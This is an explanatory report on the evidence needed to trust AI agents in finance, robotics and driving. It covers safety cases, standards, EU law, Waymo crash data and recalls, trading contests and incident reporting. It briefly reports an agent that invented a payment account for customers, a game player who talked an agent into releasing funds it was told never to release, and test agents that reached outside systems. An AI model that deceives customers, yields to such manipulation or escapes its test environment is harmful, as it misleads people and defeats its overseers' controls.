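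But old rules can contain assumptions about people. According to Freshfields (2026), the FCA's review found that several British regulatory regimes will come under increasing pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them, including the line between guidance and regulated advice. An app that describes index funds to a customer may only be giving information, but it is harder to classify one that picks a fund and buys it through her broker, particularly if the app's developer isn't a regulated firm. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) reported that the FCA planned to review the boundary of regulated activity within three to six months.

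General duties also don't tell a firm what evidence to collect, so a bank can be under a duty to control its systems for years without discovering that nobody knows how to switch off an agent. Ramasamy S proposed "action authority envelopes", which are technically enforced limits on what an agent, and any sub-agents it creates, may do without approval. Stephen T wanted firms to test their controls, citing a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American banking professionals. Asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risk, 38% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators and 34% chose kill switches.

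The best solution is probably to keep the same duties for every technology but require evidence specific to each. A bank should owe its customers the same care whether a clerk or an agent sends a payment, but only the agent needs a new test when its supplier changes the model. Regulators could put such tests in guidance, which they can revise faster than law. But they can also withdraw or narrow guidance quickly, as the American guidance shows.

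### What finance has instead of certification

None of these rules requires a regulator to certify a payment agent before it launches. Finance relies more on absorbing losses, reversing mistakes and punishing firms afterwards. Knight Capital's failure in 2012 shows how much each of these can help.

Banks and brokers hold capital to survive losses, including losses from faulty systems. Knight did not have enough capital to cover its loss of more than $460 million, and it had to raise $400 million from outside investors within a week.

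Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, but they do so sparingly because the buyers and sellers on the other side may have acted in good faith. Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks.

Compensation schemes mostly protect customers when a firm collapses. America's scheme for brokerage customers covers up to $500,000 of missing cash and securities. It doesn't cover a fall in value, so it wouldn't help a customer whose agent bought the wrong stock through a solvent broker.

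The SEC's $12 million penalty came more than a year after the failure. The penalty may lead other firms to improve their controls, but it doesn't compensate anyone who traded at a distorted price that morning.

These arrangements let firms use systems that nobody has proved safe, provided that someone can afford the losses. A firm can estimate those losses in advance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI, recommended measuring how long a firm takes to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile an agent's mistaken actions. Suppose the bank's agent can send a $2,000 payment every three seconds, or $40,000 a minute, and staff take 25 minutes to notice a fault and stop it. The agent could send $1 million to the wrong accounts in that time. If the bank usually recovers 60% of mistaken payments, it would lose $400,000. It could halve that loss by halving either the agent's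 payment rate or the time staff take to respond.

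## Safety cases and certification for robots

Because an injury cannot be undone, a robot's manufacturer needs good evidence of safety before anyone works beside the robot. The manufacturer can present that evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

### From intended use to remaining risk

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets out the usual engineering sequence. The manufacturer determines the machine's limits, identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and reduces them, repeating these steps as the design changes.

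A hypothetical robot arm on a wheeled base fetches parts for factory workers, who tell it what they need. A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls the robot.

The manufacturer has to state the robot's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is designed and approved to work. These might be a level, dry, well-lit hall with trained adults and loads of up to 5 kilograms, excluding blades and chemicals. The manufacturer also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker asking the robot for a knife.

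To identify a robot's hazards, Obi and colleagues use a distinction from the machine safety standard ISO 12100. The moving arm is a hazard, a worker within its reach is in a hazardous situation, and a broken wrist is the harm. Engineers can intervene at each point, for instance by making the arm lighter, keeping the worker farther away or adding padding. They also have to consider dropped loads, a base that tips over, and a worker pinned against a bench.

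To estimate the risk, suppose workers cross the arm's path 20 times an hour. The VLA fails to avoid them with probability f, the automatic stop fails with probability q, and a collision causes serious injury with probability s. If the failures are independent, the robot causes 20 × f × q × s serious injuries an hour on average. The manufacturer's target might be one serious injury per 10 million operating hours. At that rate, a factory with 100 of these robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, would expect one serious injury every 20 years.

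The Machinery Regulation requires risk to be reduced first through safer design, then through protective measures, and finally through warnings about the remaining risks. Making the arm slow and padded is a design measure. Stopping it when a laser scanner detects someone too close is a *safety function*. The table shows how rarely the stop may fail for the robot to meet the target.

| | Fast arm: 1 collision in 10 is serious | Slow, padded arm: 1 in 1,000 is serious |
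|---|---|---|
| VLA never avoids anyone | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| VLA fails to avoid 1 person in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |

**A safety case must show that the safety function is reliable enough.** The stop has few parts, and engineers can find out how often each one fails. Suppose it has two channels, each failing once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million demands. But if 5% of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as a power fault, the stop fails about once in 20,000 demands. For the slow arm, that failure rate is acceptable if the VLA avoids nine people in ten, but not if it never avoids anyone.

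To argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, the manufacturer now has to decide whether it can rely on the VLA for those nine people in ten.

### How much credit to give the model

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches to this decision. The "trustworthiness" perspective relies on the AI component, which developers make safer through training, testing and internal guardrails. The "dependability" perspective relies on the surrounding architecture and, in its pure form, does not count on the AI component for safety at all. They favour designs towards the dependability end of the spectrum between the two, but think both approaches have merit when done well.

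The slow arm is close to the dependability end because its VLA has to avoid only nine people in ten. By the 3N rule, about 30 encounters without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10, compared with 30,000 for one in 10,000. But the VLA has to achieve this rate in the situations where the stop fails. If the scanner misses a worker in dark clothing, the VLA's cameras may miss her too. The 30 encounters should therefore reproduce the conditions that the scanner handles badly.

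A guard may also need AI. A laser scanner can measure distance, but it can't recognise a knife in the gripper. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a first guard might use AI for perception, with simpler or different systems guarding it in turn, ending with conventional components. For the arm, one model could look for blades, and a speed limit would still apply if the model missed one. The limit would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a slow-moving knife can still cut someone.

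### A small safety case

The manufacturer's argument about collisions might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this hall, collisions with the robot seriously injure a worker less than once in 10 million operating hours |
| Argument | Low speed and padding make most collisions minor, the stop prevents nearly all of them, and the VLA avoids nine people in ten when the stop fails |
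| Evidence | Force measurements on a dummy, stopping tests with the heaviest load, deliberately introduced scanner faults, and 30 difficult encounters |
| Assumptions | At most 20 encounters an hour, a level dry floor, and no sharp loads |
| Counter-evidence | In one of 400 trials, a worker leaned over a bench and the arm passed 10 centimetres from her head without stopping |

The scanner detects legs near the floor, so the stop may fail every time someone leans over that bench. Treating the near miss as a success rate of 399 out of 400 would therefore be wrong. The manufacturer could add a sensor above the bench or prevent the arm from reaching across it, and then repeat the tests.

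The manufacturer also can't simply assume there will be no sharp loads, because the VLA chooses what to carry. If a worker says, "Bring me something to open this box," the VLA might pick up a knife that someone left on a shelf. The arm's padding would then offer little protection, and far more than one collision in 1,000 might be serious.

### Safety cases for cars that take instructions

Cars controlled by VLAs raise the same problem when passengers can tell them how to drive. Reversing may be safe on an empty driveway but deadly when a child is behind the car. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose two reusable templates, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

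A car must be able to reject dangerous instructions and follow safe ones. If it rejected every instruction, it would pass a test of dangerous requests but ignore a passenger who asked it to stop. Conventional hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so Yu and colleagues also record "safe events", in which the car should follow the instruction. They consider nine driving situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. Analysts break the overall claim into smaller ones, such as rejecting dangerous instructions at an intersection, until they can support each with evidence.

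The researchers applied their method to SimLingo, a VLA that drives using a camera, but their safety case covers it only in the CARLA driving simulator. One reason they give for accepting safe instructions is to avoid too many penalty points, which matter only in the simulator. The method also requires someone to label instructions as safe or dangerous in context, and the researchers leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work. A passenger who says "Go now" as the light turns yellow may therefore fall outside the argument. The templates are a useful guide to what a safety case should contain, but they provide little evidence that a VLA can drive safely in traffic.

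### What the main standards cover

Standards give manufacturers tested solutions to common hazards. The main standard for industrial arms is ISO 10218. Its first part covers the robot itself, including limits on its motion and force, and its second part covers the finished application. The 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011, according to OEM Magazine. It made the reliability requirements for safety functions explicit and incorporated ISO/TS 15066, the source of the separation-distance formula.

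ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) only partly covers mobile arms, because it excludes mobility hazards when an arm is attached to a driverless industrial truck. A separate standard covers such trucks, and ISO has a working draft for other industrial mobile robots.

Combining a safe arm with a safe wheeled base can create a new hazard. A braking vehicle starts to tip forward when its deceleration exceeds g × d/h, where d is the horizontal distance from its centre of gravity to the front wheels and h is the height of its centre of gravity. With the arm folded, d might be 0.3 metres and h 0.6 metres, so the limit is 4.9 m/s². With the arm raised and extended, d might shrink to 0.2 metres and h grow to 0.9 metres, lowering the limit to about 2.2 m/s². An emergency stop at 3 m/s² would then tip the robot over, even though the arm and brakes both work as specified. Bloomfield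 and Rushby warn that failures in complex systems often come from such interactions between components.

Balancing robots, including humanoids, have no dedicated ISO standard yet. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the driverless truck standard excludes machines that balance actively, and the service robot standard doesn't cover industrial workplaces. ISO is drafting a new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so the standard may not be ready before mid-2028.

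ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* covers personal and commercial uses. Two other standards address autonomy more directly. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works normally but can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. UL 4600 requires a safety case for an autonomous product, mainly a driverless vehicle, but doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

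| Standard | Status | Where learned behaviour can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218: industrial robots | Current edition published in 2025 | A force limit doesn't distinguish a box from a knife |
| ISO 13482: service robots | 2014 edition; replacement in final approval in June 2026 | Rules for physical contact don't determine whether a task makes sense |
| ISO 25785-1: balancing industrial robots | Committee draft in June 2026 | It excludes dangerous loads such as acids, but a robot might pick one up by mistake |
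| ISO 21448: hazards without a fault | Published in 2022 | Analysts can't list every situation that open-ended instructions could create |
| UL 4600: autonomous products | Third edition published in 2023 | The manufacturer still has to find convincing evidence about the model |

### What EU law requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. It covers factory and household robots but not cars, which have separate approval rules. Before selling a robot in the European Union, the manufacturer has to assess its risks and show that it meets the regulation's safety requirements. For autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, these include:

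- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that ensures a safety function must allow the recording of its safety-related decisions, with the data kept for a year.
- The risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour.

Engineers can use a geometric limit to keep a robot within a set space, but its task is harder to define. "Fetching parts and tools", for example, arguably includes fetching a knife.

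The regulation also requires an outside body to assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions, according to the European Parliament's summary. The arm's scanner and brakes use no machine learning, but the manufacturer also relies on the VLA to avoid nine people in ten, which arguably makes this avoidance a safety function. Counting on the model for even a small part of the risk reduction could therefore bring it within the rule.

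It's unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial blog, argues that it does, because training has already made the model's behaviour unpredictable. But the wording seems to better fit a model that keeps learning, so a manufacturer should seek an official view before relying on either reading.

To avoid overlapping rules, the European Union moved machinery, including robots, out of the direct scope of the AI Act's full requirements for high-risk systems. It did so in the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026. Manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

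The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Until standards for AI in machinery are available, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

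| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| December 2, 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness |
| August 2, 2028 | Corresponding AI requirements for machinery, and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other products |

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move, arguing that robust requirements are necessary where AI protects workers from injury or death. According to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, the consumer organisation BEUC warned that the Omnibus creates "dangerous loopholes", while the industry group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the machinery exemption.

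Whether the critics are right depends mostly on how the Commission writes the new requirements. A robot must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but until August 2028 it may not have to meet detailed ones on matters such as training data. The AI Act's requirements for other products start on the same day, so moving machinery to its own regime didn't cause this delay.

### When the argument follows the decision

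A safety case may merely justify a decision that a company has already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that preparing it had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying.

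Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. Yu and colleagues' method is open to this objection. It starts from the claim that the car is safe, breaks that claim into parts and searches the system's documents for evidence to support each one. Analysts can correct weaknesses they notice in the templates, but the published procedure has no separate step for trying to disprove the claim.

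Suppose the mobile arm's manufacturer discovers the near miss at the bench a week before the launch. It could preserve the claim and make the safety case consistent again by excluding situations where workers lean over benches from the operational design domain. But workers would still lean over benches, so the hazard would remain.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that a company without one can rationalise its decision just as easily, and outsiders will find it harder to see where the reasoning went wrong. This is a good reply if someone outside the project reads the case and can delay the launch. The manufacturer can also set the pass criteria before testing and record every failed trial. These measures make a late change to the operational design domain harder to hide, though they don't guarantee honesty.

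### Updates and open-ended instructions

Certification is easier for a machine that stays the same, but a VLA might get a new version every month. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires certain new protective measures. A planned monthly update might therefore not count, even if it made the robot more likely to pick up knives. The manufacturer would still have had to consider foreseeable changes in its original risk assessment, but it can't foresee everything that retraining will do.

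Keeping the safety mechanisms outside the model, as in the Simplex pattern, is a partial solution because less of the evidence has to be replaced after each update. When the mobile arm's VLA is updated, most of the evidence about the speed limit, padding and stop remains valid, but the manufacturer has to repeat the 30 difficult encounters and check which objects the new model picks up. If the safety case had relied on the VLA to fail only once in 10,000 encounters, each update would need 30,000 new encounters, which would take 1,500 hours at 20 an hour.

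Open-ended instructions are a harder problem, because no one can test everything a worker might say. Kim and colleagues consider exhaustive specification and testing infeasible in such settings. One response is to repeat the hazard analysis for every command, as SafeGate does. An assessor could then certify this procedure instead of every possible task, but would need evidence about how often its language model misses a hazard.

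A factory can avoid much of this difficulty by letting its robot fetch only items on an approved list, but such lists work less well in a home. Certification of general-purpose household robots will therefore probably rest, for some time, on weaker evidence than certification of factory robots.

### Advisory AI, financial agents and robots compared

The evidence a developer needs depends on what the system can affect and what people can do when it fails.

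| | Advisory AI | Financial agents | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The model together with its users | The model, its tools, permissions and external limits | The model, the machine, its safety functions and its surroundings |
| Main evidence | Accuracy on past cases and studies of users | Simulated markets, shadow operation and staged release | Hazard analysis, component reliability, simulation and physical tests |
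| Fallback | The user ignores the advice | Block new orders, then hedge or reduce positions | Slow down, stop or move to a safe position |
| Approval before use | Usually the firm's own | The firm's own, with mandatory pre-trade controls for trading | In the EU, the manufacturer's conformity assessment, plus an outside body for some machine-learning safety functions |

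## What deployed systems have shown so far

A safety case predicts how a system will behave in use, and field data can test that prediction. How much the data can prove depends on what the company deployed, how much work the system did, what its results were compared with, and who reported them. Driverless taxis have the largest field record, and most of it comes from one company.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

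By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways. The comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
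|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last figure is uncertain because it is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. For injuries of any kind, with about 183 crashes, the same calculation gives 79% to 85%.

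Waymo's researchers published their method in a peer-reviewed paper covering the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Both reductions have held up over nearly five times that distance.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Companies have had to report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, whereas human drivers often don't report theirs. To make the two comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo cars with no driver were involved in 64 of the crashes they judged reportable, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

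The driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer crashes with nonfatal injuries (68% to 89%). The study is a preprint, and judging crashes from short, partly redacted descriptions is subjective. But the researchers counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars, and their results agree with those of studies that used other methods.

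The two analyses differ more in their crash rates for human drivers than in their rates for Waymo. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and adjusting for this would raise 1.27 to 1.87. The same adjustment makes the two benchmarks nearly equal in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is still more than three times as high.

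Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which may well be more dangerous. That adjustment is reasonable, but it greatly affects the result. Against a benchmark of 1.87, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%.

Critics also argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with a fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Insurance data partly weaken this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than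 drivers of recent models. Drivers of the newer cars could still have been drunk or tired, so how Waymo compares with a careful driver remains an open question.

Waymo's cars also have an advantage in injury comparisons because they often travel empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed cars had nobody inside. This can't explain the whole difference, since airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries did.

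The data can't yet show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents over 271 million miles, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo also doesn't report deaths separately. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and an oncoming car then struck and killed the rider, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

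### Recalls that the crash rates missed

While these crash rates stayed low, Waymo recalled its software several times. In December 2025, it told NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, that its cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still on or its stop arm was still out (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing.

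Waymo had updated the software before it filed the recall. But most of the violations came after the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school and caused minor injuries.

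Other recalls concerned road conditions. In one, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 units of its software because cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. One cause, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547* lists 13 cars that reportedly did this in five weeks.

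In November, Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for driving in closed freeway lanes and the other for mishandling police hand signals. California had just barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

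Almost none of this appears in Waymo's published crash rates. They exclude freeways, and Waymo said that no collisions resulted from the closed-lane incidents. A car that illegally passes a school bus doesn't appear in crash data unless it hits someone. Infobae reported Koopman's warning that combined safety figures can be used as public relations to play down such cases. The crash rates are still good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but a fleet that is much safer than average can still have a specific fault that could kill a child.

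### Why the taxi record doesn't transfer to general-purpose robots

The freeway recalls show that a safety record can transfer poorly from one kind of road to another, even when the car stays the same. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets did not establish that Waymo's software could recognise a closed freeway lane. Teoh and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

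Household work differs from driving a taxi much more than freeway driving differs from street driving. A self-driving taxi only has to carry people between two points without hitting anything, on roads with markings, signals and traffic laws. A kitchen robot might get a hundred different instructions in a week, and it can cause harm even when it controls its movements perfectly, for example by mixing limescale remover with bleach.

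Robots also lack a human benchmark comparable to the one for driving. Police reports and traffic surveys give injury crashes per million miles, but no public agency counts how many hours people spend pouring cleaning products or how often they make mistakes doing it. Robots would also take a long time to build up as much experience as Waymo's cars, which have driven for about 18 million hours if they averaged 15 mph. A hundred robots working 2,000 hours a year would need 90 years to match that.

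Waymo's way of working may transfer to other systems. The company restricts where its cars drive, gives them remote help, and publishes mileage that outsiders can use to check its claims.

### Robots in factories and on video

Injury data for other robots come mostly from conventional machines. Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) identified 41 deaths. Most involved stationary robots that struck someone while moving under their own power, often during maintenance. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) found 77 accidents in American reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers or fractured bones, while mobile robots mainly injured legs and feet.

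These studies show where to put guards, but they don't give an injury rate because nobody recorded how many hours people had spent near the robots. They also tell us little about vision-language-action models (VLAs), which were hardly in use at the time.

Figure, a robot developer, has given one of the more detailed accounts of a humanoid deployment, at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It said in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. Its target was to place over 99% of parts correctly in each shift. At exactly 99%, about 900 parts would have been misplaced. Real factory work is better evidence than a demonstration video, but this deployment covered a single task and Figure reported its own results.

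It is also mainly evidence about productivity. Even if the robots had injured nobody, 1,250 hours would support only a claim that the injury rate was below about one per 400 hours, by the 3N rule. The target for the mobile arm in the previous section was one serious injury per 10 million hours.

Demonstrations provide even less evidence about safety. In 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a VLA-controlled robot making espresso for 13 hours. Many robots can't work that long without help, but the developer chose the task, the room and the day. A buyer would need to know how many attempts came before the recording and how often staff stepped in.

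### Trading with real money

In the first season of Nof1's Alpha Arena contest, in October and November 2025, six models each started with $10,000 of real money and traded cryptocurrency derivatives with leverage for about 17 days.

| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Luck could explain Qwen's return, so the result doesn't show that it was the best trader. If luck alone typically moves such an account by 8% a day, the typical swing over 17 days is about 33% (8% × √17). The best of six accounts with no skill would then gain about 42% on average, nearly twice what Qwen earned.

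The losses don't prove much about skill either, because the six models traded the same few coins over the same days, so their results weren't independent. The losses are better evidence for the value of loss limits. Three accounts lost close to half their value or more in less than three weeks, and a limit outside the model could have stopped them sooner, whatever the reason for the trades. The later season, with US technology stocks, also produced mostly losses.

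*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* names RockAlpha and Composer as products whose agents already manage real capital outside contests, but that doesn't show how well the agents perform. A broker could provide much better evidence by publishing audited results for every account that uses an agent, including closed accounts, alongside the results of similar customers who trade for themselves.

Some of the best-known losses involve cryptocurrency. In November 2024, a player in a public game called Freysa persuaded an agent to hand over about $47,000 that it had been instructed never to release. In March 2025, an agent called AIXBT transferred out about $106,000 in cryptocurrency after an intruder gained access to its control panel. The first loss exposed a weakness in the model's judgment, while the second was mainly a failure of access control. A loss rate can't be calculated from these cases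 because nobody counted the agents that lost no money.

Results have been more encouraging for systems with less authority, such as the bank's fraud agent, whose rules need analysts' approval. The deployment is large and fraud losses are a meaningful outcome, but the bank compared its losses only with the previous year's, when fraudsters may have behaved differently.

### A shop run by Claude

In a test called Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner, restocked the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

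Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. A spending limit might have prevented the bad purchases, but it would not have led Claude to accept that offer.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. One of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, added as chief executive, helped less. It approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because both agents ran on the same kind of model.

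The experiment covered very few shops, and many of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking the agent, so it can't show how often an agent would fail in an ordinary business. But the result was embarrassing for Anthropic's own model, and Anthropic published it anyway, so there is less reason than usual to suspect that the developer reported only its successes.

### Six gaps in the evidence

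| Gap | Why it matters | Data that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing exposure counts | A number of accidents isn't a rate | Miles, robot hours near people, and orders sent, for each software version |
| Unreported near misses | Serious harm is too rare to give early warning | Emergency stops, human interventions and blocked orders |
| Self-selected results | Companies can publish their best site or account | Measures chosen in advance, with results for every robot and account |
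| Few stressed markets | Agents may behave differently in a crash | Order records from volatile days, with the information each agent had |
| Few physical trials | Simulation can misjudge contact, friction and sensors | Independent trials on several robots in many homes and workplaces |
| No common incident reporting | Outsiders can't compare companies | Shared definitions and a single record for each incident |

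The exposure gap is the easiest to close, because operators already have the data. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate because only Waymo had published enough mileage data. They recommend requiring every company to report mileage by month, location and mode of operation.

A trend in incident counts can mislead without matching data on exposure, such as miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that reported driverless-car incidents rose slightly while incidents per mile fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the mileage data covered only California, while the incidents came from several places.

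Near misses are useful because they are common. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles are too few to show whether a new software version is worse than the last, but the school bus violations exposed a fault within months. A broker could similarly count how often its pre-trade controls block an agent's orders. A rising count might mean that the agent had got worse, but it might also mean that the agent was placing more orders or that the market had become more volatile, so the broker would need to track those too.

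Stressed markets are harder to study because researchers cannot schedule a crash. Brokers can keep complete records now so that researchers can study the next crash afterwards. Robot developers could pay independent laboratories to run physical trials and agree in advance to publish the results. More testing also brings risk, because a test environment may not contain an agent's effects. In 2026, AI laboratories' agents reached outside systems during tests. CNA reported one such case involving an OpenAI agent.

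### Reporting schemes that already exist

Several schemes already collect incidents, but each covers only part of the problem.

| Scheme | What it collects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order, since 2021 | Crashes involving automated vehicles in the United States | Mileage, and most near misses |
| American workplace safety reports | Deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and losses of an eye | Hours of robot use, and most close calls |
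| The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Major technology incidents at financial firms | Harmful trades by an agent that is working normally, in many cases |
| AI Incident Database | Public reports of harm or near harm from AI | Incidents that nobody publicised, and exposure |

NHTSA's scheme is the most useful of these for comparing AI with people, but companies often filed several reports on the same crash, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. A rule change in June 2025 raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. This makes comparison with police data easier but removes some small incidents that might have given early warning. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

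Financial firms already report technology failures to their supervisors, and in 2025 the Financial Stability Board published a common format for these reports. Supervisors could add fields for an agent's model version, tools, permissions and human approvals. The Board designed the format for operational incidents, so supervisors would also have to decide whether a bad trade by a functioning agent counts as one.

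It is unclear how ready banks are to report such failures. In the Wolters Kluwer survey of bankers, 38% called failure reporting their bank's weakest area and 34% named AI kill switches. Wang and Saxena cite the survey as showing that 72% of American banks lack kill switches or failure-reporting protocols, but that figure seems to be the sum of these two percentages. A bank can have a protocol even in its weakest area, so the survey doesn't show that 72% have none.

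Aviation has a good model for reporting near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes that harmed nobody, with some protection from penalties. Robot operators and trading firms could adopt a similar system, as long as it didn't excuse them from reporting actual harm. It would work best alongside automatic logs, since employees can report only the near misses they notice.
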